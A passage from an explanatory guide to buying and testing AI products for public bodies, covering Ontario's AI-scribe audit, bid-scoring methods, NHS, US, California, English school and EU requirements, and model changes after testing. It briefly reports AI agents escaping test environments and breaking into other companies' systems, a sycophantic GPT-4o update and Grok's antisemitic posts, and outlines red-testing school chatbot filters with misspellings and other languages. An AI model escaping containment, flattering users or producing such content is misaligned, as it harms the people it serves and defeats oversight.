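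Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases. This is more useful than heavier weights, which would still let a vendor offset bad notes with high scores on other criteria. In its reply, the agency said the minimums will emphasize security and privacy but did not mention accuracy. It also agreed to require bias test results and said it would "consider" live demonstrations.

### Can doctors catch the errors?

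Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that "doctors make any final decisions" on matters such as prescribing, according to CP24 (2026). He also emphasized that the errors had come up in testing.

The minister has a point, since the audit doesn't show that a wrong note from an approved product harmed a patient, and a doctor who reads the note carefully should catch many errors. Participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting generally favored wider use of AI in healthcare, as long as safeguards kept pace and people reviewed the output.

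But OntarioMD only advised doctors to review the notes, and the products didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether future products could require this confirmation. Even a conscientious doctor may find a missing detail harder to notice than a wrong drug, especially at the end of a long day. Reviewing notes also takes time, so a product with fewer errors is worth more to a doctor, but the scoring gave vendors little credit for making fewer errors.

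The minister's argument would be much weaker for a chatbot. A resident who asks about an eviction appeal usually reads the answer without any expert checking it first, so the buyer has to catch serious faults before residents use the product.

### Three ways to compare bids

Suppose three vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are bidding to supply the city's chatbot. The city scores them out of 100 and also has the results of its own tests. All figures are invented.

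| | Maximum | Minimum | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 | 12 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| Care with residents in distress | 20 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Security and privacy | 20 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 16 |
| Price | 25 | None | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| Local support | 15 | None | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **72** | **82** | **78** |
| Wrong answers to 600 ordinary questions | Limit: 3 | | 2 | 24 | 3 |
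| Dangerous replies in 200 sensitive conversations | Limit: 0 | | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the city goes by the weighted total, Birch wins. It gave eight times as many wrong answers as the city's limit allows, but its low price and local office made up for them in the score. Doubling the weight of accuracy would put Cedar first with 94 points out of 120, followed by Birch with 90 and Alder, the most accurate product, with 89. Birch would still be above a 70% pass mark. Weighted totals work well for things a buyer is happy to trade against one another, such as price and training, but a vendor's local office doesn't help a tenant who loses an appeal because of a wrong deadline.

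Minimum scores stop a vendor from making up for a bad result on one criterion with good results on another. Birch's 8 for accuracy is below the minimum of 12, so the city rejects it and Cedar wins. But good results can still offset bad ones within a criterion. The evaluators gave Cedar 14 for care with residents in distress because they liked its warm tone and the way it handled most of the conversations, and the score doesn't show that two of its replies were dangerous.

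A pass-or-fail test deals with that problem. The city's limit for dangerous replies is zero, so Cedar fails. Birch fails the accuracy test, which leaves Alder, the vendor with the lowest total and the highest price. The city could buy from Alder, or it could let Cedar fix the fault and then retest Cedar with new conversations.

Pass-or-fail tests can also be too strict. If Supply Ontario had required flawless notes for both recordings, it would have approved none of the 20 vendors. Eleven would have passed a rule against invented content, and eight would have passed a rule requiring the right drug. Buyers should save such tests for failures they would not accept regardless of price.

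Minimum scores can be unreliable near the cutoff. If the minimum is 12 points, a vendor with 11 may be no worse than one with 12, and an evaluator who knows the minimum may be tempted to add a point so that the vendor passes. Having two evaluators score separately before they compare results can reduce this risk.

The city can combine the three methods. It would first reject any product that failed a test for dangerous behavior or serious inaccuracy, then apply minimum scores to subjects that need judgment, such as security. Finally, it would use the weighted total to choose among the remaining vendors. Price would affect the choice only at this last step. If no vendors remained, the city could delay the purchase or ask for a narrower product, such as one that only helps residents find the right web page.

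The city also has to decide how many points each kind of evidence can earn. In Ontario, vendors could earn points for bias controls by describing them, and the approved vendors averaged 6 out of 10 without having to supply test results. The city could give no points for a bare declaration, up to half for the vendor's own test with transcripts, and full marks only for an outside report or the city's own results. This could be hard on a small vendor that hasn't yet paid for a security audit. The city could let that vendor compete but wait to sign until someone has read the audit report. Ontario also accepted promises to send documents later, but it approved vendors without receiving them.

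### England's self-certified registry

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, runs a registry of similar products and calls them "ambient voice technology". It opened the registry with 19 suppliers on January 16, 2026 (NHS England, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026), and the registry listed 30 by October 8 (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

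The official notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), sets out what suppliers have to submit. In the version from February 2026, the list included:

- prices, product information and details of how the product connects to patient record systems;
- a recorded video of up to three minutes for each capability;
- a document on accuracy, performance monitoring, limits and bias;
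- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study;
- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's standard assessment for digital health products, with the certificates it calls for;
- proof of registration as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, and of safety monitoring after release;
- a signed declaration about the product's capabilities and performance.

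A procurement team checks that the submission is complete, normally within two weeks, and gives feedback on the three-minute videos, which a vendor can record as many times as it likes. The process doesn't include running the products on recordings that the NHS has chosen. In this respect, it is weaker than Ontario's, where medical professionals at least compared each product's notes with the same two consultations.

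*Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that NHS England "does not endorse any of the suppliers" on its list and carries out only "preliminary completion checks". According to the registry page, the local NHS organization is responsible for all assurance and decisions.

The January press release was less careful, describing the products as "being backed by the NHS". It cited a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, in which clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. The researchers studied one AI-scribing tool, so their results are not evidence about every supplier on the registry. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, from an NHS-linked program that helps organizations buy and use these products, says the products' impact on cost and safety is still not well understood.

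There are good legal and practical reasons to keep responsibility local. A hospital can't transfer its duty of care for patients to a supplier, and NHS England warns that the hospital may be liable if the supplier doesn't accept responsibility or lacks sufficient cover. A product may also work well with one hospital's record system and badly with another's, or have trouble with a regional accent that the supplier never tested.

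Under the guidance, each organization should prepare its own safety case and list of hazards, and obtain the supplier's clinical safety report. It should also confirm that the product works for people with different accents and collect its own performance data. The supplier must meet the requirements even during a pilot, which may last up to four months.

Weighing suppliers' evidence is a lot of work for a small doctors' practice, and much of that work is the same for every buyer. NHS organizations can see the evidence through the procurement team, so they don't have to collect it again, but someone still has to judge it. The practice can ask its regional health board for help. A national body could run one shared test of accuracy, leaving local organizations to check how the product works with their own systems and patients.

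Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organization, did something closer to this when it offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free year with an AI note-taker. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an outside advisory group set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. Most regions then let clinicians choose any approved vendor, while Nova Scotia picked one for the whole province. About 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation found the product valuable. That is good evidence that clinicians liked it, but the C.D. Howe Institute gives no accuracy results, so it is hard to know whether Infoway's testing caught errors better than Ontario's.

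### When the rules for a list change

The Ontario auditor cited England's requirement for Class I registration as an example of how another health system tried to limit inaccurate notes. England's position changed less than three months later. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July 29 letter written jointly with the medicines and devices regulator, explains that a product is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe and summarize conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Products that support diagnosis or treatment still need registration.

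NHS England revised the registry notice on the same day and removed Class I registration from the list of what suppliers must demonstrate, but the opening paragraph still requires it. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, says in one place that suppliers need registration "where applicable" and in another that they "will generally need" it to be listed. A hospital should therefore ask each supplier whether it is registered and, if not, why it doesn't need to be. The guidance advises organizations to assess this independently rather than rely on the supplier's declaration.

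The Royal College of Physicians objected to the change because these products select the important details for a summary as well as transcribing. The Ontario results support this concern, since 17 of the 20 products left out key mental health details from at least one of the recordings. Registration alone wouldn't show whether a product leaves out such details, but dropping it removes one outside requirement for some of the products on the list.

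### What a listing tells a buyer

A place on an approved supplier list, like a certificate, is a claim about status, and a buyer must find out what the vendor had to do to get it in order to interpret it. Neither Ontario's 371 points nor England's complete set of documents shows that a product writes accurate notes.

Two doctors who study health technology write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026) that Ontario assured physicians that approved products met its "requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". Physicians could easily have assumed that the province had checked this itself, but it relied on vendors' own information. The two doctors consider that reliance a more important finding than the errors in the scribes' notes. That seems right for a buyer, because a vendor may fix a particular error in its next version, but a list that relies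 on unchecked claims will be unreliable for every product on it.

Official lists can also lend credibility to advertising. Supply Ontario's vendor profiles include one for a product that offers "fast, accurate, and secure clinical documentation", which a doctor could mistake for the agency's own finding. Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, reported that another approved product's website carried testimonials from doctors who appeared not to exist. A few phone calls to the supposed customers might have revealed this before approval.

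Lists are still useful because they narrow a crowded market, spare each buyer from negotiating basic terms and give staff an alternative to tools they find online. The Ontario auditor describes a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool, used by a former staff member, recorded a discussion of patients in September 2024 and sent the notes to current and former staff. Ontario didn't yet have an approved list. A list might not have prevented the breach, since doctors in Ontario may still buy unlisted products, but it would have given the hospital approved products to consider first.

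Some buyers require vendors to be listed on a registry and then do their own assessment. Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, planned to buy a note-taker in autumn 2026, according to a notice on Stotles, a website that tracks public tenders. Bidders had to be on the self-certified registry, and the trust planned to send shortlisted vendors its own capability assessment. This is a sensible use of the registry, as long as the second assessment examines the product's output and not just more declarations.

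A buyer can also ask the organization that runs the list for each vendor's score on each criterion, the evaluators' comments, the test output, and the date and product version. A clinic choosing from Ontario's list would learn more from a vendor's two test notes than from its total score. If the clinic couldn't get the notes, its staff could act out ten consultations, including a change of medication and a passing mention of anxiety, and compare what was said with the notes from two or three trial accounts.

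## What governments require vendors to show

Some governments specify what an AI vendor must show before a public body buys its product or a school uses it. Other buyers can use the same requirements, and a vendor that sells to a US federal agency should already have the documents. How much the requirements establish depends on what the vendor has to show, who checks it, and what happens if it is false. The rules in the US, California and England mostly leave the checking to the vendor or the buyer.

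### The federal memo and its two principles

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, turned the order into contract rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-26-04, requires every new federal contract for a large language model to address two principles.

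The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from slanting its answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

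A buyer can test whether a chatbot's answers are true, but every current model makes some mistakes, and the memo sets no acceptable error rate. Neutrality is harder to check because part of the principle concerns what the developer intended. Suppose an agency asks a model to write 200 pairs of speeches praising a politician, with the two requests in each pair identical except for the politician's party. The model refuses only the Republican speech in 14 pairs and only the Democratic one in 3. If the model had no slant, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the agency would have good evidence of a slant but would not know whether anyone had intended it.

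The memo covers models built into other products, so it applies to a chatbot that an agency buys from a reseller. It doesn't cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo's principles there. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its purchasing staff in October how to support those principles. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to models they get under a free, open-source license. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

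### What agencies must request and what they may request

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which usually comes from the developer;
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles. A general email inbox is enough.

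A reseller could supply all four, using the developer's card, without having tested its own product.

An agency may ask for more information if it needs it to judge whether the model follows the principles, and the memo suggests this may apply to chatbots for the public. The additional information falls into four groups. The first is how the developer trained and configured the model, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any red teaming for bias. The second is test results, such as the vendor's bias tests and its method for running them. The third is the controls the agency would get, such as tools for comparing models or a feature that makes the chatbot cite its sources. The fourth is whatever a reseller has added to another company's model.

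The optional list is much more useful to a chatbot buyer than the required one. A city could copy the request about resellers' additions almost word for word, because it covers the filters, system prompts and extra training that a developer's system card leaves out.

One item on the optional list lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. Read literally, that includes US state governments, so a vendor that added a filter to satisfy a California law might have to disclose it to a federal agency.

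Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Companies that sell access to a private model guard its weights closely because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Ordinary buyers lose very little by not having the weights, since they can test a chatbot without them.

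Another reason the memo gives for flexibility is that a vendor further from the developer generally has less information. This matches what small vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues about the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets. An agency that demanded full training details from every reseller might end up buying only from the largest companies. The memo also notes that the principles matter more for some products than others. Ideological neutrality, for example, is less relevant to a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

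If a vendor violates the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract. To make this easier, agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment. The word also matters under the False Claims Act, a federal law that can make a contractor pay triple damages for a knowingly false statement that was material to payment, though a court would decide for itself whether the statement was material, whatever the contract said. It would also be difficult to prove that a vendor knew its chatbot wasn't neutral, but much easier to prove that it had invented a test score, which is another reason to ask for figures.

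### The Energy Department's version

Each agency has to apply M-26-04 in its own contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff dated May 8, is stricter than the memo in several ways.

Before asking for bids, the office that wants an AI product must assess the product's likely effects on matters such as privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity, and rate its impact as low, moderate or high. A high-impact product needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, as well as legal and security reviews. The call for bids should set minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, which M-26-04 doesn't require. The product must then be tested for accuracy, bias, security and reliability before anyone uses it in their work. The letter doesn't specify who should run those tests.

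The contract clause attached to the letter is weaker. In it, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, so the chatbot could get one answer in ten wrong without the contractor clearly breaching the clause. Suppose the department buys a chatbot to answer employees' questions about travel expenses, and 20 of its 200 answers are wrong. If the contract also set a 98% accuracy threshold, the department could cite the error rate as a breach. With only the clause, it would have to argue that the contractor's processes were unreasonable or ask for corrections under another paragraph, which covers repeated or systemic errors.

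The clause handles neutrality better because it describes behavior. The product must not systematically favor or disfavor any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. The department could test that with pairs of questions, without proving intent.

The letter is inconsistent about who checks the product. Its guidance mentions "independent testing", but the clause has the contractor test its own product for bias, confirm each year that it still complies, and provide a summary on request. The clause is also unclear about who writes the tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A buyer copying this clause should reword that phrase to specify that the buyer chooses the questions.

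The consequences are more specific than those in M-26-04. If the contractor materially fails to comply, the department can send it a notice and set a deadline for it to fix the problem at its own expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, stop using part of the product, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or move to terminate the contract. The evaluation may worry a contractor more than the withheld payment because other agencies consider past performance when they choose suppliers.

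The letter doesn't yet apply to the management and operating contracts through which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says research uses are too complex for the current policy and promises further guidance.

### Is vendor self-evaluation enough?

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that M-26-04 relies too much on vendors to judge themselves. Hickok works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has pressed for years for independent evaluation of government AI systems. She notes that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI, M-25-22, called for independent evaluation, while M-26-04 accepts vendors' own benchmark scores. More than 20 public purchasing officials she interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent.

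M-26-04 adds to the earlier memo without replacing it, so agencies can still arrange outside tests, but an agency that follows only M-26-04 may not have any.

Hickok also objects that the memo sets no minimum content for system cards. xAI published its card for Grok 4 only after releasing the model, and she reports that the updated card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias". A vendor could satisfy an agency's request for a system card with that one, even though the memo is largely about bias.

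Existing contracts are another gap. Agencies have to add the new requirements to them only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before using an option to extend. Hickok gives the example of xAI's agreement to supply Grok to federal agencies, which runs for 18 months from September 2025. Agencies could therefore use Grok under the old terms until about March 2027, more than a year after the memo came out.

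She is less convincing when she says that complaints about bad answers will mostly go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The memo also requires each agency to create a process for its own staff to report such answers. But it doesn't say that complaints from members of the public who use a government chatbot must reach the agency. A city can avoid this gap by having complaints sent to its own staff, with a copy to the vendor.

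She also argues that a language model has no way to determine whether a statement is true. An agency can still apply the first principle, because it can compare a model's answers with an answer key without knowing how the model arrived at them. The more serious problem is that the memo doesn't say how many wrong answers are too many.

OMB's restraint is reasonable for model weights and for facts that a reseller can't learn. It is harder to defend for tests of the finished product, because every vendor can test what it sells and every agency can ask someone else to repeat the test. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the General Services Administration has already moved in this direction with a new contract clause that lets the government run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety.

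### How far "unbiased" overlaps with "safe"

The truth-seeking principle covers some of the failures that matter most to a city. A federal chatbot would violate it by misstating the law as badly as New York's MyCity chatbot did, or by inventing an answer when its documents didn't contain one.

Many other dangerous answers violate neither principle. A chatbot can be truthful and politically neutral while giving a suicidal user accurate information about lethal doses, telling a 13-year-old how to buy a knife, or answering a resident's question about divorce without noticing that she has described being beaten. A federal vendor could therefore satisfy both principles and still fail half the tests in the city's plan.

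M-26-04 mentions safety filters and red teaming only in the optional list, and it describes the red teaming as protection against bias. The Energy Department's clause goes a little further by requiring a way for users to report harmful answers as well as biased ones, and by letting the department ask what adversarial testing the contractor did before release. Neither document requires the vendor to show how often its product gives dangerous advice.

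The principles could sometimes conflict with a safeguard. For example, if a resident asks which drugs are most dangerous in combination, a filter may block a truthful answer. An agency should specify in the contract how it wants such questions handled, so that a vendor can't defend a dangerous answer by saying it was true.

### California's certifications

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also used the state's buying power to influence AI companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on March 30, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against three kinds of misuse or harm:

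- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful discrimination and surveillance.

Despite their name, these certifications would be self-attestations, since the order doesn't name anyone to check the company's statements. The requirement to explain could make them more useful than a checked box. A buyer can't test a sentence like "We have safeguards against discrimination." But if the vendor explains that it sends the same housing questions in English, Spanish and Vietnamese each month and investigates any differences, the state can ask for last month's results and try a few of the questions itself.

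California and the federal government also mean different things by bias. M-26-04 mostly addresses political slant, while California's order addresses discrimination and civil rights. A chatbot could treat both political parties the same and still give worse answers to people who write in Spanish, so the same bias report probably won't satisfy both governments.

The three areas don't include ordinary factual errors. The order lets the departments add other areas, and a state agency that runs a benefits chatbot would need them to add this one. The order also calls for a pilot of an AI application or website that helps Californians find services after events such as a disaster or job loss, and wrong advice from that tool could cost someone money.

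The recommendations were due on July 28, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *California publishes executive order on AI*, but the state does not appear to have published them. They won't bind vendors by themselves, because the order provides only that the certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting. Baker Botts describes the order as unenforceable in itself, although later action by state agencies could bind companies. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* adds that agencies don't have to re-examine contracts they have already signed.

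The order also sets no penalty for a false attestation. It calls for separate recommendations on suspending contractors after a court finds that they unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Suspension could keep a serious offender out of state contracts, but only after a lawsuit, and it wouldn't apply to a vendor that had only exaggerated how well its filters work. For now, a California city that wants attestations should require them in its own call for bids and make them part of the contract.

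California has moved faster on outside checks. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These laws could eventually help buyers find a qualified tester, but not soon, because officials have until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria and application procedures for the verification organizations (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

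In November, Governor Newsom's office also proposed requiring AI companies to meet the state's baseline standards and undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The proposals came largely in response to AI agents that had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, so they may improve the safety of powerful models more than the accuracy of a benefits chatbot. They are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

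### England's standards for schools

England has the most detailed description of how a conversational AI product should behave. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for AI used in schools and colleges. The department published them in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation on January 19, 2026. The standards now cover 13 areas.

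| Area | What the department expects | How a school could check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A clear purpose and intended age group, with evidence for any claims | Compare the stated purpose with the advertising |
| Educational use cases | The supplier's choice from a list of uses, such as marking or tutoring | See whether the school's planned use is included |
| Filtering | Built-in, reliable blocking of harmful content | Send test messages from a pupil account |
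| Monitoring and reporting | Records of conversations and alerts to staff | Trigger an alert and time its arrival |
| Security | Resistance to attempts to get around safeguards | Try common tricks and look for staff settings in a pupil account |
| Privacy and data protection | A clear privacy notice and a lawful reason for using personal data | Ask a few pupils to explain the notice |
| Intellectual property | No commercial use of pupils' or teachers' work without permission | Find the contract term on training AI models |
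| Design and testing | Realistic testing, repeated for new versions | Ask for the test records for the current version |
| Governance | A risk assessment, a complaints process and available safety policies | Read the assessment and ask who handles complaints |
| Cognitive development | Hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Paste in a homework question and demand the answer |
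| Emotional and social development | No humanlike character, and limits on time spent | Look for names, avatars and phrases such as "I think" |
| Mental health | Detection of distress and referral to human help | Write messages a distressed pupil might send |
| Manipulation | No flattery, false confidence or pressure | Propose a bad idea and see whether the product praises it |

The standards on filtering, monitoring, cognitive development, emotional development and mental health apply only to products that pupils use. The other standards also apply to products for teachers.

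Several of these standards are specific enough for a buyer to test in minutes. MagicSchool's Raina character would clearly have failed the emotional development standard, under which suppliers should avoid names, avatars and characters that suggest personhood unless a short, clearly framed exercise needs them. A product that gives a pupil a finished essay on request would also clearly fail the cognitive development standard.

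Other standards depend on judgment. A product should detect signs of distress, including sudden increases in night-time use and phrases such as "no one will help", and should always direct the pupil to human help. Always doing so is a stricter standard than Common Sense Media's 95% minimum, and no test could prove that a product meets it, so the school would have to decide how many missed referrals it could accept, and in which situations it could accept none.

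Under the monitoring standards, products should report how long each pupil uses them and how much emotional information the pupil shares, without revealing what the pupil wrote. This may help a teacher notice a child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot. But it also creates a sensitive record about every child, so before switching the feature on, the school should see what a real report looks like and find out who can open it.

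### The filtering and testing standards in detail

Under the filtering standard, a product must "effectively and reliably" prevent pupils from getting harmful or inappropriate content. It should keep filtering throughout a conversation, adjust to the pupil's age and needs, and take the context of a message into account. It should recognize prohibited content in images, in several languages, and in common misspellings and abbreviations. The protection should be the same on a school laptop and on a pupil's own phone when the pupil uses a school account. The supplier should update the filters as new kinds of harmful content appear.

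The standard usefully covers long conversations and less common languages, both of which have weakened other products' safeguards. Its requirement to take context into account also matters for avoiding over-refusal, because history pupils must be able to ask about genocide and biology pupils about reproduction.

The 2026 update also requires products to have built-in filters. In *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, the education law firm Stone King calls this a positive change from relying on add-ons. Built-in filters should make testing simpler, since a school can examine one complete product. With an add-on, each supplier could blame the other for a failure.

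The testing standard is much vaguer. It calls for "sufficient" testing with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and for more testing before a new version or model is released. Suppliers of products for children should involve children in the tests. The standard doesn't specify a number of conversations, so one supplier might consider 50 sufficient and another 50,000. It also doesn't specify a failure rate or grading method, or require an outside tester.

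The department is still working out what the standards mean in practice. It has asked the University of Oxford's education department to help build an online resource, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations that illustrate the standards. Examples would help with standards such as the one on flattery, where a supplier and a teacher could honestly disagree about whether "great start!" breaks it.

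England is firmer than the US about suppliers' responsibility. The supplier that deals with the school must make sure that companies further up the supply chain, such as the developer of the language model, meet any standards that depend on them. In the US, M-26-04 tells agencies to allow for how little a reseller may know. The English approach gives a reseller a reason not to sell a product to schools if it knows too little about the model to judge whether the product is safe.

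However, no official body checks compliance with the standards, and they don't create even a self-certified list like the NHS registry of AI note-takers. SWGfL, an online safety charity, described the 2025 version as non-statutory, meaning that it doesn't itself create legal duties, though some of the laws it refers to do. For example, a supplier that misuses pupils' personal data may break data protection law whether or not it claims to meet the standards.

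### Checking a supplier's statement of compliance

Suppliers have started publishing their own compliance tables. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI* marks the company's product for schools "Aligned" on filtering. Its note describes "comprehensive filtering" that combines ChatGPT-5 with the company's own moderation, continuously updated and reviewed by teachers. The note gives a school some idea of how the filter works, but it doesn't show what the filter failed to block, how many messages anyone tested or in which languages.

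Teachmate (2026) shows why a school has to read the wording of such tables closely. The company says the filtering and monitoring standards don't apply to its product because only teachers use it. This is a correct reading of the standards, and Teachmate says it filters content anyway. But a school that read only the statement's title, in which Teachmate claims to comply with the updated standards, might assume the product had met all of them. If teachers planned to let pupils type into it during lessons, the school would need to ask for evidence on the standards the company had said don't apply.

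Suppose a secondary school is considering a homework chatbot whose supplier has written "Aligned" beside all 13 areas. The school could start by asking for the risk assessment, the test records for the current version and an account with the same settings as a pupil's. Under the standards, suppliers should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", so a supplier that claims to meet them has little reason to object.

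For the filtering test, staff could write 15 requests for harmful content, based on problems the school has dealt with. They would send each request in four forms, making 60 conversations: in plain English, with the misspellings and abbreviations pupils use, in Polish, and after ten ordinary messages about homework. Staff should play the pupils so that children aren't exposed to the answers. They should also ask 15 legitimate questions on difficult subjects and repeat a few of the harmful requests on a phone.

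Finding no failures would be encouraging but limited evidence. If the 60 conversations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 5%, or 18% if only the 15 underlying requests were counted. The school could use this test to reject a bad product, but a clean result wouldn't justify telling parents that the filter "effectively and reliably" blocks everything harmful.

The alert system needs its own test. Schools in England have a designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils from harm. Under the standards, the product should collect and confirm that person's contact details during setup and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time. The school could enter the right details, type "I don't want to be alive any more" from a test account at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and see whether and when someone responds. If the alert goes to an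 inbox that nobody reads until Monday, a real pupil would get no help from the school all weekend, even though the product may have worked as designed.

If the supplier's statement is false, the school's legal options depend mostly on its contract. English law also allows a buyer to claim for misrepresentation if a false statement of fact persuaded it to sign. A claim of "comprehensive filtering" may be too vague to count as false, so before buying, the school should try to get a written statement that is much easier to disprove, such as "Blocked all 400 test messages in English and Polish in May 2026".

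### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Of these governments, only the European Union has put such duties into a general law with fines. That law, the AI Act, was passed in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Three sets of its duties can help someone buying a chatbot.

The simplest requirement comes from Article 50 of the EU AI Act and has applied since August 2, 2026. A company that provides a chatbot must design it to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A buyer can check this by opening a conversation, and should repeat the check by phone if the product has a voice version. The disclosure may make people more careful, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

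The second applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required them to give companies that build products on their models documentation covering the models' capabilities and limits and some information about their training data. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. Some open-source models are exempt. The documents go to the vendor, so a city that buys a finished chatbot has no automatic right to see them. It can still ask the vendor what they contain, and a European vendor that says it knows nothing about its model should have to explain why.

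The third set would help buyers most, but it covers few chatbots. A system that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits, or that grades students' work, generally counts as high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains how to apply for benefits generally doesn't. Providers of high-risk systems must give buyers instructions that state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Most vendors left this information out of the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets. For most uses in education and public benefits, though, the provider alone assesses its compliance.

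The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027, for uses such as education and benefits. A buyer should check the current text of the Act for the date. Until the duties apply, it can ask for the same accuracy figures in its call for bids.

### The requirements compared

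| Rules | What the vendor must show | Who checks | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-26-04 | Four basic items, including a use policy and a model or system card; more if the agency asks | The agency, mostly from the vendor's documents | Termination if the vendor refuses to fix a violation |
| Energy Department letter and clause | The same kinds of document, plus yearly bias and accuracy checks on request | Mainly the contractor; the letter also requires tests before use but names no tester | A deadline to fix the problem, then withheld payment, a poor evaluation or termination |
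| California order N-5-26 | An attestation and explanation covering three areas, if the state adopts the certifications | Nobody named | No specific penalty |
| England's school standards | Evidence that the product meets the standards for its use | The supplier, and any school that chooses to test | No penalty in the standards; contract and other laws may apply |
| EU AI Act: chatbots | That users know they are dealing with AI | National authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
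| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Documentation for companies that build on the model | The European Commission | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Accuracy figures, instructions and a compliance assessment | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | Fines, and possible removal from the market |

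## Changes after the test and the contract terms that deal with them

A test describes the product on the day of the test. A chatbot that passes in March may run on a different model by May, and the vendor may have made the change without breaking any promise. After that, the buyer has to rely mostly on its contract, which it has the most power to negotiate before signing.

### Why a product that passed can behave differently

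Companies that develop AI models often retire old ones. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a recent example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. A vendor using the old model had 61 days to move all its customers to another one. Those customers' earlier test results would then describe a model they no longer used.

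A developer can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Vendors can often avoid such changes by using a dated version of a model, which the developer is supposed to leave unchanged.

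Vendors change their own parts of the product too. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. It said the change was independent of the underlying language model and had been active for 16 hours. A test of the model alone would have missed the problem. Filters can also change without the vendor doing anything. For example, AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters.

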